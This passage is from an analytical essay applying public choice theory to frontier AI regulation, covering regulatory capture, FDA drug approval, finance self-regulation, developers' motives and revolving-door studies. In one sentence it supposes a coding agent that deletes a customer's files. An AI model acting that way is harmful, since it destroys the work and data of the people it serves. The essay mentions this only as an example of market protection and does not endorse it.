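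Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent may make them miss some real cases. The requirement also excludes from their definition of capture a kind of failure that seems likely in AI. An agency's engineers and a developer's engineers may have studied together and formed the same views about which risks matter before either group had a job. The agency could then serve the industry's interests without anyone at a developer having planned it, and the public would be no better off than if someone had.

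### How much capture is too much

Suppose a testing rule for frontier models prevents $900 million of expected damage a year and costs $300 million. Lobbyists then get the tests rewritten to suit the largest developers, which costs the public another $200 million. The public is still $400 million better off than with no rule. If the lobbying had cost the public $700 million, the public would have been $100 million worse off than with no rule.

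Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is strong when the loss it causes (*C*) is greater than the regulation's benefit minus its ordinary cost (*B* − *K*), and weak when the loss is smaller. They also allow for a minimum net benefit that a rule must bring to be worth having, which lowers the cutoff. Only strong capture justifies scrapping a rule or replacing the agency. They suspect that strong capture is rare and that weak capture is nearly everywhere.

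Capture matters even if preventing a catastrophe is worth so much that *B* − *K* would exceed any plausible *C*, because lobbying can destroy the benefit itself. If developers persuade the agency to drop the one test that would have caught a dangerous model, the public keeps paying for the paperwork but loses most of the protection. Moss and Carpenter think such pressure to weaken or remove rules is now probably much more common than pressure to keep out competitors.

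They also judge capture by comparing regulation with no regulation, whereas Buchanan wanted to compare each institution with the feasible alternatives. A weakly captured agency could be better than an unregulated market and still be worse than, say, strict liability in the courts.

### Reputation as a selfish reason to do good work

Moss and Carpenter's cases suggest that small, well-organised groups win less often than Olson's theory implies. In 1980, after newspapers and television covered the contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress made polluters pay to clean up toxic waste despite the chemical industry's fierce objections. American mine regulators enforce the rules more aggressively after a well-publicised disaster. These examples are only partly reassuring for AI, because this kind of response depends on a disaster that people can see and survive.

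Agencies also differ in how well they resist pressure between disasters. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had kept more independence from their industries, and he attributed this partly to their own scientific expertise.

Carpenter's theory of reputation explains why expertise would have this effect. He set it out most fully in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An agency's power depends on what legislators, judges, companies, professionals and journalists believe about its competence. Judges defer to an agency they think knows its subject, and companies hesitate to defy it. Officials who want that power have a selfish reason to get decisions right, or at least those that outsiders can check.

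The theory therefore doesn't need to assume benevolence, and it meets Buchanan's demand for one model of motives. A restaurant owner who keeps a clean kitchen for fear of bad reviews has much the same incentive. Posner made a related argument that agency heads compete for money from the legislature every year, and that a reputation for economy and hard work helps them get it. Their staff also want the agency to look competent, because many hope for private jobs later. Niskanen also assumed that agencies want larger budgets, but he predicted waste because he assumed legislators can't tell what the work should cost, whereas Posner assumed they notice when an agency is lazy.

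### The dispute over drug approval

The FDA is the usual example of an agency with a strong reputation, and critics of regulation often accuse it of causing deaths. Its powers were modest at first, when a 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them after they had gone on sale. In the 1930s Congress required review before sale, and in 1962 it also required companies to prove that a drug works. The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative sold in Europe caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up the American application by asking for more evidence, and the newspapers made her a hero.

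A company now tests a new drug on animals, then on healthy people for basic toxicity, and then on patients for safety and effectiveness. It submits the results to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell the drug. This takes years, and patients who need the drug may die in the meantime. Peltzman concluded in 1973 that patients had lost much more from the drugs the 1962 law delayed or deterred than they had saved by not buying useless ones.

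An example shows what such an estimate depends on. Suppose companies have ten new drugs ready. Nine would each save 1,000 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 20,000 people before doctors noticed. Nobody knows which one is deadly, but a year of trials would reveal it.

- The year of waiting costs 9,000 lives and prevents 20,000 deaths, so the trials save 11,000 lives on balance.
- If the agency insists on a second year that reveals nothing new, another 9,000 people die and the net gain falls to 2,000.
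- If the bad drug would have killed only 5,000 people, even the first year of trials costs 4,000 lives on balance.

An agency can save lives overall and still demand too much evidence. Critics can estimate the harm from delay fairly easily, by multiplying a good drug's yearly benefit by the time patients waited for it. They have much more difficulty counting the deaths that trials prevent, because the drugs that would have caused them never go on sale. The estimate of harm from delay also depends on the trials themselves, which showed which drugs were safe.

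Companies would run some trials even if no regulator required them, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that there would be fewer, because a company will usually launch a product on weaker evidence than a regulator would accept. They also argue that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. Hiring more reviewers would therefore recover only part of the lost time, and the main question is how much evidence to require. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether the FDA requires the right amount.

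The FDA's concern for its reputation explains some of its behaviour better than capture by industry or simple fear of blame does. In the late 1980s AIDS activists protested outside its headquarters and made the victims of delay as visible as the victims of bad drugs. The agency created faster routes to approval. In some areas of medicine it now approves most or all new drugs on the basis of stand-in measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Capture doesn't explain this change well, because an agency that had given in to the industry would have had little reason to wait for the protests. Nor does fear of approving a harmful drug, which alone would have given the agency no reason to speed up.

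The theory also predicts that an agency will neglect work that few people see. Companies often promise further studies as part of an approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. Journalists cover approvals, but hardly anyone reports that a follow-up study is late. An AI agency that depended on its reputation might likewise take great care in deciding whether to approve a model's release and much less in monitoring the model afterwards.

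A drug company has a reputation with the agency to protect, because it earns most from its newest products and will soon need another approval. This can give large companies an advantage even when the agency has not been captured, if reviewers already know their work. The need for future approvals also gives the agency more leverage than the power to impose fines would. Meyers West and Kak (2024), in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, write that rich technology companies often treat fines as an item in the annual budget. AI developers depend on a steady stream of new models, so they would have a similar reason to stay on good terms with an agency that could refuse to approve one.

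### Whether distrust makes officials worse

Reputation theorists accept that officials respond to incentives, but other critics of public choice dispute how selfish officials are, which is an empirical question. In a 1991 book, the political scientist Leif Lewin collected evidence from several Western democracies that voters, politicians and bureaucrats often act for the public good.

Munger (2011), in *Self-Interest and Public Interest*, replies for the public choice side. He accepts Lewin's evidence and says that nobody believes people are purely selfish, since a society of such people would spend all its effort guarding against fraud. Public choice theorists ask what would happen if officials were self-interested so that the rules will still work when some of them are. Munger imagines James Madison, who helped design the American separation of powers, being told that officials often act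 in the public interest and answering that the rules have to allow for the times when they don't.

That is a good defence of cautious rules, but it gives much less support to predictions about what officials at a particular agency will do, such as Ball's story about California's Frontier Model Division. A prediction needs evidence about those officials and what they stand to gain.

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey thinks even the cautious rules can backfire. He criticizes the tradition, going back to David Hume, of writing constitutions as if every politician were a knave. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) identify two arguments for doing so. The first is that people are knaves unless something restrains them. The second is that harm grows disproportionately with the size of a departure from the ideal, so the worst officials matter more than the average. The earlier tax example has this property,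 because the loss is half the square of the error. Two officials who each miss the efficient output by 10 units cause a total loss of $100, while one perfect official and one who misses by 20 cause $200.

Frey's *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* objects that laws which express distrust may destroy goodwill they can't replace. Economists call this crowding out. In the best-known example, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to fine them for it. The parents had apparently felt an obligation to the staff to be on time, but then treated the fine as the price of being late.

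An AI agency could make the same mistake and end up with selfish staff because it wrote its rules for selfish people. Suppose a researcher turns down a much higher salary at a developer because she wants to prevent a disaster. If the agency makes her account for every hour and treats every conversation with a former colleague as suspicious, she may leave, and her replacement may care mostly about the pension.

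How often this happens is uncertain. Frey surveys laboratory and field studies and finds that outside incentives can strengthen people's inner motives as well as weaken them, and that this effect outweighs the ordinary effect of the incentive only in particular cases. Parents at a day-care centre also have much less to gain from misbehaving than an official who could help a trillion-dollar company. *In defense of knavish constitutions*, a reply to Frey in *Public Choice*, argues instead that politics creates knaves under any constitution, and that firm limits do more to cultivate virtue than trust does.

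Julian Le Grand, a British social policy scholar who advised Tony Blair's government, took a middle position. According to Progressive Britain's *Pawn star* (2004), he thought the founders of the welfare state had wrongly assumed that all public servants were "knights" devoted to the public, when they often behaved like knaves. In *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy*, Le Grand (2006) looked for policies that strike a balance between treating public servants as knights and treating them as knaves. Frey also wants a constitution strict enough to deter exploitation, so he and Le Grand disagree with Buchanan mainly about how much distrust to build into the limits on government.

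In their 1988 article "Is Public Choice Immoral?", Brennan and Buchanan considered whether their own theory might erode confidence in government. In a passage that Cafe Hayek reprints, they called their model of politics realistic and even cynical, but said it was morally defensible if its purpose was to improve the rules. In their view, the theorist should advise all citizens on how alternative rules would work, rather than preach to officials or expect them to behave better than their incentives lead them to.

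This may satisfy someone who finds the theory insulting, because the theory is meant to find better rules, not to blame officials. But it doesn't answer Frey, who was criticising the rules the theory's proponents would recommend. If those rules change what officials want, a designer who assumes fixed motives has overlooked one of the rules' effects. Buchanan found the same kind of mistake in the case for a corrective tax.

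### Who wants an expert AI agency

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an influential proposal for stronger oversight, written by 24 people from universities, think tanks, law and AI companies. It gives three reasons why frontier models might need their own regulation: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and the models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. The paper calls for safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and enforcement of the standards. It suggests either a supervisory authority with power to punish violations or a licence requirement for releasing frontier models and perhaps for developing them.

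Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which a follower of Stigler would see as a possible sign that the industry wanted regulation for its own benefit. But they also warned against overregulation and presented the licence as only one option. Governments have since adopted parts of the programme, mainly reporting duties and, in the EU, enforcement powers, but neither Congress nor the American states that legislated required a licence.

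The US government has restricted models anyway. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in July that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It thought the government might have created an "FDA for AI" without formally setting one up.

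In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the same events. They argue that the government keeps stretching laws written for other purposes to cover new technology, much as programmers patch old code until nobody can safely change it. They want Congress to create an expert agency with its own rules. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider regulation by presidential pressure less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart also doubt that an industry body could do the job alone, because the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers depends on a public agency and nearly a century of securities law.

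The best argument for an AI agency is one Buchanan could accept, because it compares two real institutions, an agency and the White House. If a president will restrict dangerous models whether or not an agency exists, abolishing the agency doesn't keep politics out of the decision. A developer that disagrees with an agency can ask a court whether the agency followed its statute, so it has less reason to seek political favour than a developer negotiating privately with the White House.

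But the agency they propose would have a very wide remit, covering safety testing, competition and data protection. Moss and Carpenter's collection contains evidence for and against such a remit. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, and found that voters and legislators had pushed it towards industry by giving it potentially incompatible aims. An agency that had to promote competition among AI developers while holding back unsafe models might have a similar problem. But Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that an office with general responsibilities is harder to capture than one that deals with a single issue.

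### What drug regulators had

Supporters can't establish their case just by pointing to a good agency in another field. Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that made drug approval workable and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stable product to approve | A molecule stays the same after approval | Developers and users can modify a model |
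| Tests that measure the danger | Doctors have long studied harms such as liver damage | Researchers lack established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Tests that regulators can observe | Companies register drugs before testing them on people | Developers run many tests privately and choose what to share |
| Ways to stop unapproved products | Doctors, insurers and police all help | Large data centres are detectable, but developers can move abroad |

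They judged in 2024 that AI probably did not yet meet the conditions, but they did not think this was permanent. Drug regulators also started without good tests and developed them alongside advances in statistics and cancer research, helped by their demand for evidence. Resources explain some of the gap. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody watched AI developers nearly as closely.

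Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best when an industry has only a few large companies, because a regulator can keep track of them. This condition is awkward for supporters, since Stigler would expect those same companies to organise and lobby most effectively. The American health agencies apparently avoided depending on the companies they regulated for expertise, and supporters would need to show that an AI agency could do the same while closely watching a small group of developers.

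The FDA acquired its main powers over more than half a century, from 1906 to 1962, several of them after a product had hurt people. Carpenter and Ezell recommend that AI regulators learn in a similar way, starting with lighter rules such as incident reporting and adding to them as tests improve. They acknowledge that this may fail for the most severe risks, because a society might not recover from the disaster it was supposed to learn from. An AI agency would have to become competent through small incidents and tests, before a disaster comparable to thalidomide happened.

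## The case that AI companies deserve the same suspicion

Under Buchanan's symmetry principle, anyone who won't presume that officials are benevolent can't presume it of executives either. An AI safety agency that is still learning its job may make bad decisions for years, and critics of regulation often infer from this that governments should leave developers alone. That inference is unjustified unless they also explain how developers would behave.

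In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, Brennan and Buchanan compared choosing rules to hiring a builder. A customer asks about several builders' reputations and picks one she trusts. Her lawyer then writes the contract as if the builder were out to cheat her, because the contract is meant to protect her if he is. She doesn't think any worse of him for it. A legislator who admires the people running an AI developer can likewise write rules for it as if it were untrustworthy, if only because those people may leave.

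The chapter also uses Adam Smith's point that people get their meat whether or not the butcher is kind, because he wants their money. AI companies' customers have the same protection, since a firm can stop paying for a coding agent that deletes its files. But the hospital in the earlier example lacks this protection, because it may never have bought anything from the developer whose model helped a stranger attack its network.

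### Comparing a bad agency with bad companies

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose releasing a model earns its developer $10 million and has no other benefit. A disaster would do $5 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $500 million before going bankrupt. A risky model has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, and a safe one has a 0.05% chance.

| In millions of dollars | Risky model | Safe model |
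| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from release | 10 | 10 |
| Average harm | 50 | 2.5 |
| Average harm that the developer bears | 5 | 0.25 |
| Developer's net gain | 5 | 9.75 |
| Society's net gain | −40 | 7.5 |

The developer profits from both kinds of model, so it releases both. An official who is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful models blocks both, so society neither gains nor loses. If a share *p* of models is risky, society gains an average of 7.5(1 − *p*) − 40*p* per model from free release, which is positive only if *p* is below about 16%.

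So even if the official is selfish, a critic who favours free release still has to argue that fewer than about one model in six is risky, and someone who favours the total block has to argue that the share is higher.

Most agencies would do better than a total block. Suppose another agency tests each model at no cost. It stops three quarters of the risky ones but also stops a quarter of the safe ones by mistake. These are society's average gains from 100 models, in millions of dollars:

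| Risky models in 100 | Free release | Total block | Error-prone testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 560 | 0 | 500 |
| 20 | −200 | 0 | 250 |
| 40 | −1,150 | 0 | −62.5 |

Each of the three policies is best in one row. The error-prone agency is best when between about 6% and 36% of models are risky, even though it makes both kinds of mistakes.

The answer also depends on benefits to users, which the example leaves out, and on the size of the disaster. If users gained another $10 million from every release, free release would beat a total block until about 37% of models were risky. Larger disasters strengthen the case for blocking. If the harm were $50 billion, even the safe models would cost society more than they brought in, but the developer would still release everything because it could lose only $500 million. Bankruptcy limits a company's concern about very large disasters, just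 as the loss of a career limits an official's. Stricter liability is appealing because a developer that had to bear more than $1 billion of the original harm would hold back the risky models on its own.

### Asking permission to slow down together

Developers say competition makes them take more risk than they would like. *Adapting financial regulation’s institutional model*, a proposal for supervised self-regulation, quotes Anthropic as explaining that it dropped a safety guarantee on new models because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers to faster competitors, so executives may sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to go first.

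In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing that the major developers slow down together, with outside evaluators working in the companies' offices to check that they kept their word. *Against AI regulatory capture* (Erickson 2026), a hostile newspaper column, reports that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day. Amodei also wrote that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the US government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to delay model releases could look like such a restraint.

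David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Suspending it could have that effect even if Amodei is sincere. In the earlier licence example, developers who agreed to supply only 60 units would profit as much as they did from free licences. They would earn most by supplying 40, so if safety required a cut to 60, they would have a reason to conclude that it required 40.

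Other kinds of cooperation don't restrict supply. For example, two developers don't raise prices by sharing a test for whether a model can help make a weapon. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that the mere possibility of prosecution deters cautious companies from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers could fix this without giving up the core principles of antitrust law. A comment published by the Mercatus Center notes that the antitrust agencies have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and asked for views on replacing them. New guidance could safely cover shared tests and incident reports. An agreement on pace, which Amodei's plan depends on, is much harder to permit.

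Erickson also objects that Amodei asked Congress for transparency and outside audits but didn't mention product liability. Audits, like other fixed costs, favour large companies, whereas liability grows with the damage a product does. This is a reasonable but weak test of motive, since an essay can leave something out for many reasons. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down, and that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what it contains. People can check the first claim against each proposal, for example by seeing whether it exempts small developers.

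### Trump's accord and its critics

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release. The Trump administration publicly resisted anything like an FDA for AI, though officials privately admitted that they couldn't leave the industry entirely alone. By autumn Trump was calling for the industry to police itself. On 29 September executives came to the White House to sign a voluntary safety pact, which he described as "almost a constitution".

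KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found venture capitalists and founders in San Francisco delighted with the White House's position. Their approval is about as informative as a large developer's support for licensing. Start-ups and their investors would bear the cost of complying with safety rules, so they gain if there are none.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, is one of the pact's main critics. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, had already made the general argument that "Power does not regulate itself." In *The empty national AI policy framework*, they ask whether the people who wield AI's power or democratic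 institutions that answer to the public will write its rules.

Buchanan would have agreed with them about the companies and then asked who regulates the democratic institutions. But Wheeler doesn't want officials to dictate every practice. In 2024 he and Blair Levin proposed in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* that government act more as an overseer of safety standards, and they named the American Medical Association as an example of collaboration in the public interest. The example is awkward because Milton Friedman chose the same association as his main example of a profession that used standards to keep newcomers out.

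In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in The New Republic, Timothy Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but similarly warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Elizabeth Wilkins, who runs the progressive think tank the Roosevelt Institute, complained that companies were raising the alarm about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) wants public oversight that includes workers and civil society.

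Noah and Wilkins distrust the developers' proposals much as Sacks does, but they want more regulation and he wants less. Suspicion of Anthropic therefore can't settle how much regulation there should be. Sacks needs to show that unregulated developers would do less harm than a public regulator, and Noah and Wilkins need to show that the regulator would resist the companies they distrust.

The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is more conciliatory, arguing that the pact could work if the government backed it with binding enforcement or federal oversight. The administration had considered a similar arrangement in the summer.

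### How self-regulation worked in finance

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that US officials were considering an independent body to vet AI models with the industry's input (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The body was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and would also have reported to the SEC.

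Part of a FINRA-style body for AI already exists. Every major American developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates its members' work on risk. Lawfare points out that, unlike FINRA, the Forum has no statutory powers, compulsory membership or government supervision. Supporters also think a private body could keep up with AI better than federal rulemaking does. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes this argument. It also mentions that the newspaper had published a case a year earlier for abolishing such bodies because they were opaque and unaccountable.

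Graham Steele, a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, concludes from financial history that industry bodies can be one part of AI regulation but never the whole of it (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, 2026). He worries that the government will respond to alarming news about AI by locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors.

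The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, gives him some support. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. If competition would have cut the gap to 12.5 cents, an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares lost an extra $125. The association was supposed to police these dealers, who were its members, and in 1996 the SEC took action against it for failing to do so properly.

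After the scandal, people from outside the industry had to hold a majority on the association's board. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let the industry hold the majority. A safeguard created because of a scandal may therefore be removed once the scandal is forgotten.

The crisis of 2008 is a closer precedent for Trump's pact. Under a programme that began in 2004, the five largest American investment banks agreed to let the SEC supervise their whole business, and any of them could withdraw. Four years later one had gone bankrupt, two had found buyers and two had become bank holding companies. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". But the SEC's inspector general found that the agency's staff had seen warning signs at Bear Stearns,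 one of the five, and had not made it reduce its risks. The programme was flawed because the banks could leave, but also because the SEC was timid in supervising them.

A government that supervises a private regulator can also end up controlling it. The Cato Institute described in August how the SEC gradually took over more of FINRA's rules and decisions, until FINRA was doing the daily work under federal control. Cato thought some of this was justified, because such bodies can fine their members and exclude them from the market. An AI body with the same powers would worry anyone who accepts Stigler's theory, because established developers could use it to decide who was allowed to compete with them if the government supervised it loosely. Close supervision would make it much like the public agency it was meant to replace.

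### Reading motives from conduct

Developers' behaviour in late 2026 offers some evidence of what they care about, though most of it fits more than one explanation. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so the announcement was risky. However, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

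A cynic can say that Anthropic got good publicity for a trivial sacrifice. A defender can say that no company acting alone could achieve much more, which is why Amodei wants a joint slowdown. Both accounts predict a short delay, so the delay isn't evidence for one over the other. A decision to wait that lost Anthropic its lead would be better evidence. But Anthropic dropped a guarantee under competitive pressure, which suggests that outsiders shouldn't count on it to make such a decision, whatever its executives would prefer.

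OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October is harder to interpret. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

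Suppose a drug agency had dismissed three inspectors after a dispute over what they told an outside auditor. A public choice economist would point out that the managers had an interest in limiting what the auditor learned, and would want an independent review of the decision. OpenAI's managers have the same kind of interest. The researchers also have an interest in being believed, and a developer may have good reasons to keep some information confidential. The sensible response to this uncertainty is an outside review, which doesn't require deciding in advance who is lying.

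Even real safety work is ambiguous evidence of a developer's motives. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that developers can use it to influence the law, for example by using evaluations and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A developer can say that it already tests for a danger and that a law would only add paperwork. If a $50 million testing programme prevents a rule that would have cost the developer $200 million, it saves the developer money even if the developer doesn't care about safety.

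Yew and Judge's argument gives officials a reason to have someone else check the tests, but it doesn't show that the tests are bad. Concluding that they are would repeat Stigler's mistake of inferring a law's purpose from who gains by it.

### Power inside the companies

Andrew Hall, a political economist who has helped design outside oversight for Meta, thinks AI companies have neglected the problem that constitutions exist to solve. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), he examines the document Anthropic calls a constitution, in which it describes how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, seize illegitimate power. Hall admires the document but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time. The company could also retrain Claude to approve of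 whatever the company does.

Hall compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia who favoured religious tolerance and opposed torture. No institution bound Frederick's successors to his values. Hall contrasts this with England after 1688. Before then, the Crown had often broken the terms of its loans, so lenders charged it more. Afterwards, major changes to taxes or loan terms needed Parliament's consent, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove the king, so it was in his own interest to keep to the agreed terms.

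Hall suggests that Anthropic begin with an outside board of five to seven members, whose only job would be to prevent a dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI system. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review if its members voted for a delay or employees petitioned for one. Anthropic could address the worry about competitors by promising to accept the board only if OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted equivalent ones, as countries do in arms control.

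The proposal follows Buchanan's advice by changing the rules instead of asking for better executives. It is also open to his objection, since board members have private interests too, including careers and friendships. Hall's main safeguard is that Anthropic could not dismiss the board or rewrite its contract on its own. He concedes that no outside body yet has the technical competence to evaluate frontier models.

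Anthropic has since changed who controls it, though not in the way Hall wanted. Under the structure in its October 2026 filing to sell shares, a trust whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock can elect most of the board. Fortune reported that a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Investors who want faster or slower releases will find it hard to overrule the founders. The founders' control ends once their company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, so the arrangement doesn't settle how those who hold power after them will use it.

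## What moves the officials who oversee AI

The economist Peter Leeson argues in *How Much Benevolence is Benevolence Enough?* that policy may be no better even if most officials care about the public to some degree. His argument bears on AI regulation because supporters who don't believe officials are selfless may still expect that degree of concern to improve policy at least somewhat.

### Partly benevolent officials

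Leeson imagines two politicians who share control over policy. Each can make good policy or cater to special interests. A purely selfish politician does best by catering to them, whatever the other does, so both cater. Leeson then supposes that each politician would most like both to make good policy, but would rather cater than turn down favours while the other collects them.

To see what follows, give each outcome an invented score for how much an official likes it, counting both her own gain and her concern for the public:

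| | The other official serves the public | The other official caters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She serves the public | 4 | 0 |
| She caters to interests | 3 | 2 |

If she thinks the other official will serve the public with probability *p*, serving is worth 4*p* to her and catering is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Serving is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that he will serve, serving is worth 2.4 and catering 2.6, so she caters. He may have equally good intentions and reason the same way. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each go after a hare if they doubt the others will help.

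Leeson thinks politicians will seldom trust each other enough to rely on a bargain, because voters pay too little attention to punish one who breaks it. He concludes that "Unless benevolence is total, policy looks the same," but this overstates his result. The only stable outcome for selfish politicians is that both cater, but if they are partly benevolent, it is also stable for both to serve the public, since neither wants to stop once both are doing so.

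His algebra also needs correcting. He calculates the threshold from the money each politician receives, and he assumes that a politician who caters alone receives more than he would if both made good policy. Any figures that fit this assumption put the threshold above 100%, so no amount of trust would be enough. The scores have to include the official's concern for the public, as those in the table do.

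Leeson was writing about politicians, and career officials differ in ways that lower the threshold. An evaluator who reports a danger that her colleague ignored may later get some credit for it. If that credit raises her score for serving the public alone from 0 to 1, she needs to be only 50% sure that he will serve it too.

Career officials also deal with each other for years. Suppose the two work together for ten years and each can see what the other does. She serves the public in the first year and continues only if he did too. If he follows the same plan, she scores 40 over the decade. If he always caters, she scores 0 in the first year and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 18. If she had catered from the start, she would have scored 21 with a colleague who follows the plan and 20 with one who always caters. Serving first is therefore the better bet if there is more than about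 a 10% chance that he follows the plan.

This works only if she can see what he did. If he quietly cuts a worrying paragraph from an evaluation, she may never find out. Leeson's pessimism therefore fits secretive agencies better than open ones, and it fits political appointees who leave after eighteen months better than career staff.

### Officials who leave for industry

Leeson does not specify what special interests offer regulators. For many regulators, it is a better-paid job, and economists have studied how the prospect of such a job affects regulators' work.

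deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, started from two opposite predictions about trial lawyers at the SEC. A lawyer who hopes to join a private firm might go easy on defendants to make friends, or she might prosecute hard to show how good she is. The researchers traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. To measure toughness, the researchers looked at the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether she charged the company's chief executive.

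On average, the SEC lawyers who left for law firms had been no more lenient than the others, and when their cases brought in damages, the amounts were larger. Lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on every measure. Damages in their SEC cases were 28% higher if the firm they later joined was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than in the middle of the range. There were a few signs of leniency, for example among lawyers who joined specialist firms that already employed many SEC alumni, but only on some measures.

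However, the study covered only cases that the SEC had filed. An SEC lawyer who wanted to do someone a favour could have kept a case from being filed, and the SEC doesn't release data on investigations that end without charges. *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), a report from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticised the study for covering "only a sliver of the SEC's work". deHaan and colleagues acknowledged the gap. They compared cases heavily covered by the press, which the SEC could hardly have dropped, with the rest and found no difference in toughness.

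Patent examiners allow a cleaner test because the US patent office assigns them applications roughly at random within their technical field. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Most of the hiring firms were law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also granted 6.2–11% more to other firms in the same ZIP code, where they might also have hoped to work. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Later inventors cited the favoured patents 21–27% less often, which suggests the examiners let weaker applications through.

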